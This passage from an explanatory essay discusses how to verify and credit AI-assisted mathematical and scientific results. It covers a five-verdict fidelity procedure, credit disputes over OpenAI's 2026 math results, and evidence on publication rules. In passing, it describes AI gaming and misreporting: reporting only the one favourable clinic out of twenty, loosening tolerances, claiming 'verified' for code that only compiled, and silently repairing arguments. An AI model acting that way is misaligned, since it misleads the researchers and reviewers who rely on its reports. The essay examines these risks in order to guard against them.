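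At H4 she accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper. If she replaces 12 with 8, the sentence becomes a new claim, which passes.

The procedure has five possible verdicts. They appear below from worst to best, and when several apply, the worst one counts.

| Verdict | Meaning | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The original script, which averages only the sixty patients |
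| Undecided | Nobody can yet establish fidelity | "The largest value is 0.37", until the author says whether 0.37 is exact |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The claim of 12 points, tested on all hundred patients |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The cubic inequality, which GPT-6 Astra proved in Lean with different factors from the author's |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference | A Lean proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n* |

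A changed statement ranks below a failed proof because a reader would mistake it for an answer to the author's question. A reader who sees "not proven" knows that the question is still open.

The procedure also lists ten things an AI system may not do without human approval. These include loosening a tolerance, reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled, and repairing the author's argument without saying so.

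It also has gaps. A "faithful" verdict on the 8 points wouldn't show that the drug works, because 5 of those points would have occurred with a placebo. The statistical version corrects for multiple comparisons only if the plan specifies a correction, so if an AI system tested twenty clinics and reported only the one that showed a good result by chance, that claim could also pass.

When there are many results, Eigner and colleagues suggest that people focus on claims where the tools disagree or the software found two readings. They concede that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, it will show no sign of a problem. This is a real risk in their own implementation, because one AI model writes the code for all the tools and the plain-language descriptions of what that code checks.

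### Credit for earlier work

A correct proof can still fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses. That was the complaint about OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, in which reviewers have not confirmed any errors. Howlett describes two cases in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

The first concerns how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. OpenAI's proof improved the best known estimate. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that the key argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by him and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented it as its own. He said this was effectively plagiarism and that the company was acting "in a deliberate way".

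The second concerns groups, the structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. OpenAI proved that at least one group is not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a particular way. According to Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, the crucial step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both, still called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

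OpenAI later corrected its announcement, which had claimed there had been no progress on these problems for a decade. Fournier-Facio blames publicity for the error. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas in the paper itself. His account makes Miller's charge of deliberate misconduct harder to accept for the group theory result, though it doesn't excuse a missing citation in the other result. A model can reproduce an argument with no record of its source, and a person who hasn't seen the 2016 paper may not recognise the idea.

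Alper and colleagues had addressed this two months earlier. They argue that because AI tools are bad at attribution, authors who use them have a duty to search for the sources of a result, and should state openly if they can't trace them. This goes beyond the usual duty to cite what one has read, but it seems fair because the author benefits from all the text the model was trained on.

Crediting earlier work also makes a result easier to check. If OpenAI had cited Miller's paper, a referee could have compared the two versions of the argument and concentrated on what was new. An accurate history of the result lets readers judge how much the model contributed.

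The last part of the procedure by Eigner and colleagues deals with how to credit the person and the AI. It counts the turns in their conversation that changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for success. It gives no overall "AI share" because nobody can weigh one good correction against thousands of lines of code. This record would not have helped Miller, because finding his paper required a literature search, which is closer to the novelty check in the list by Ding and colleagues.

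### Which rules go beyond the computation

Rules about data and code require little more than a computation that others can check. Most of the newer rules about AI add to this requirement, and a few don't require a checkable computation at all.

| Source of the rule | Checkable computation | What else it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Formal proof where feasible | Tools used, sources, human responsibility | Voluntary |
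| Fields medallists' letter | Not mentioned | Proper write-up, new methods, citations | An appeal, with no specific rule |
| arXiv | Not required | Use of AI, human responsibility | Moderators can refuse a paper |
| *Nature* | Data and code | Use of AI; exclusions in life-science papers | Editors can refuse a paper |
| *Science* | Data and code | Use of AI, with full prompts | Editors can refuse a paper |
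| Ding and colleagues | Code, seeds and traces | Selection, novelty, human intervention | Proposal |
| Eigner and colleagues | Claims, code and tool output | Fidelity, and who decided what | Proposal |

There is little evidence that any of these rules helps people find errors. Eigner and colleagues say they haven't measured how often their procedure detects a mismatch or how long it takes. Older rules in other fields give some idea of what to expect.

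In 2011, *Science* began requiring authors to share data and code on request. Victoria Stodden and two colleagues later took a random sample of 204 papers published under that policy. They obtained the material for 44% and reproduced the findings of 26%. The policy probably made some errors easier to find, but the team still lacked the material to check more than half of the papers.

Checklists have done worse when nobody enforced them. In a randomised trial, the journal *PLOS ONE* asked some researchers submitting animal studies to fill in a standard reporting checklist, and didn't ask the rest. No published paper in either group met all the checklist's requirements.

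Requiring researchers to register their trials and main outcomes publicly in advance has a better record. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers registered in advance, only 2 did. Trials changed in other ways over those years, but the most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer choose the most flattering outcome after the trial.

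The same rule would be harder to apply to AI. A trial takes years, so its registration date is evidence that the plan came before the results. An AI system can run a thousand analyses of an existing dataset in an afternoon and then register the best one. Registration would work only if whoever holds the data released them after the plan was public.

For AI results, the best evidence favours publishing the trace, since auditors found far more of the planted errors in DiscoveryAgent's reports when they had its records. But that experiment didn't test a rule requiring records, which might produce incomplete ones. A journal could test such a rule by planting one error in each of 160 AI-assisted papers, with the authors' consent, and giving referees the required records for half of the papers. If referees normally caught 20% of the errors and the records raised this to 40%, the trial would have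 about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
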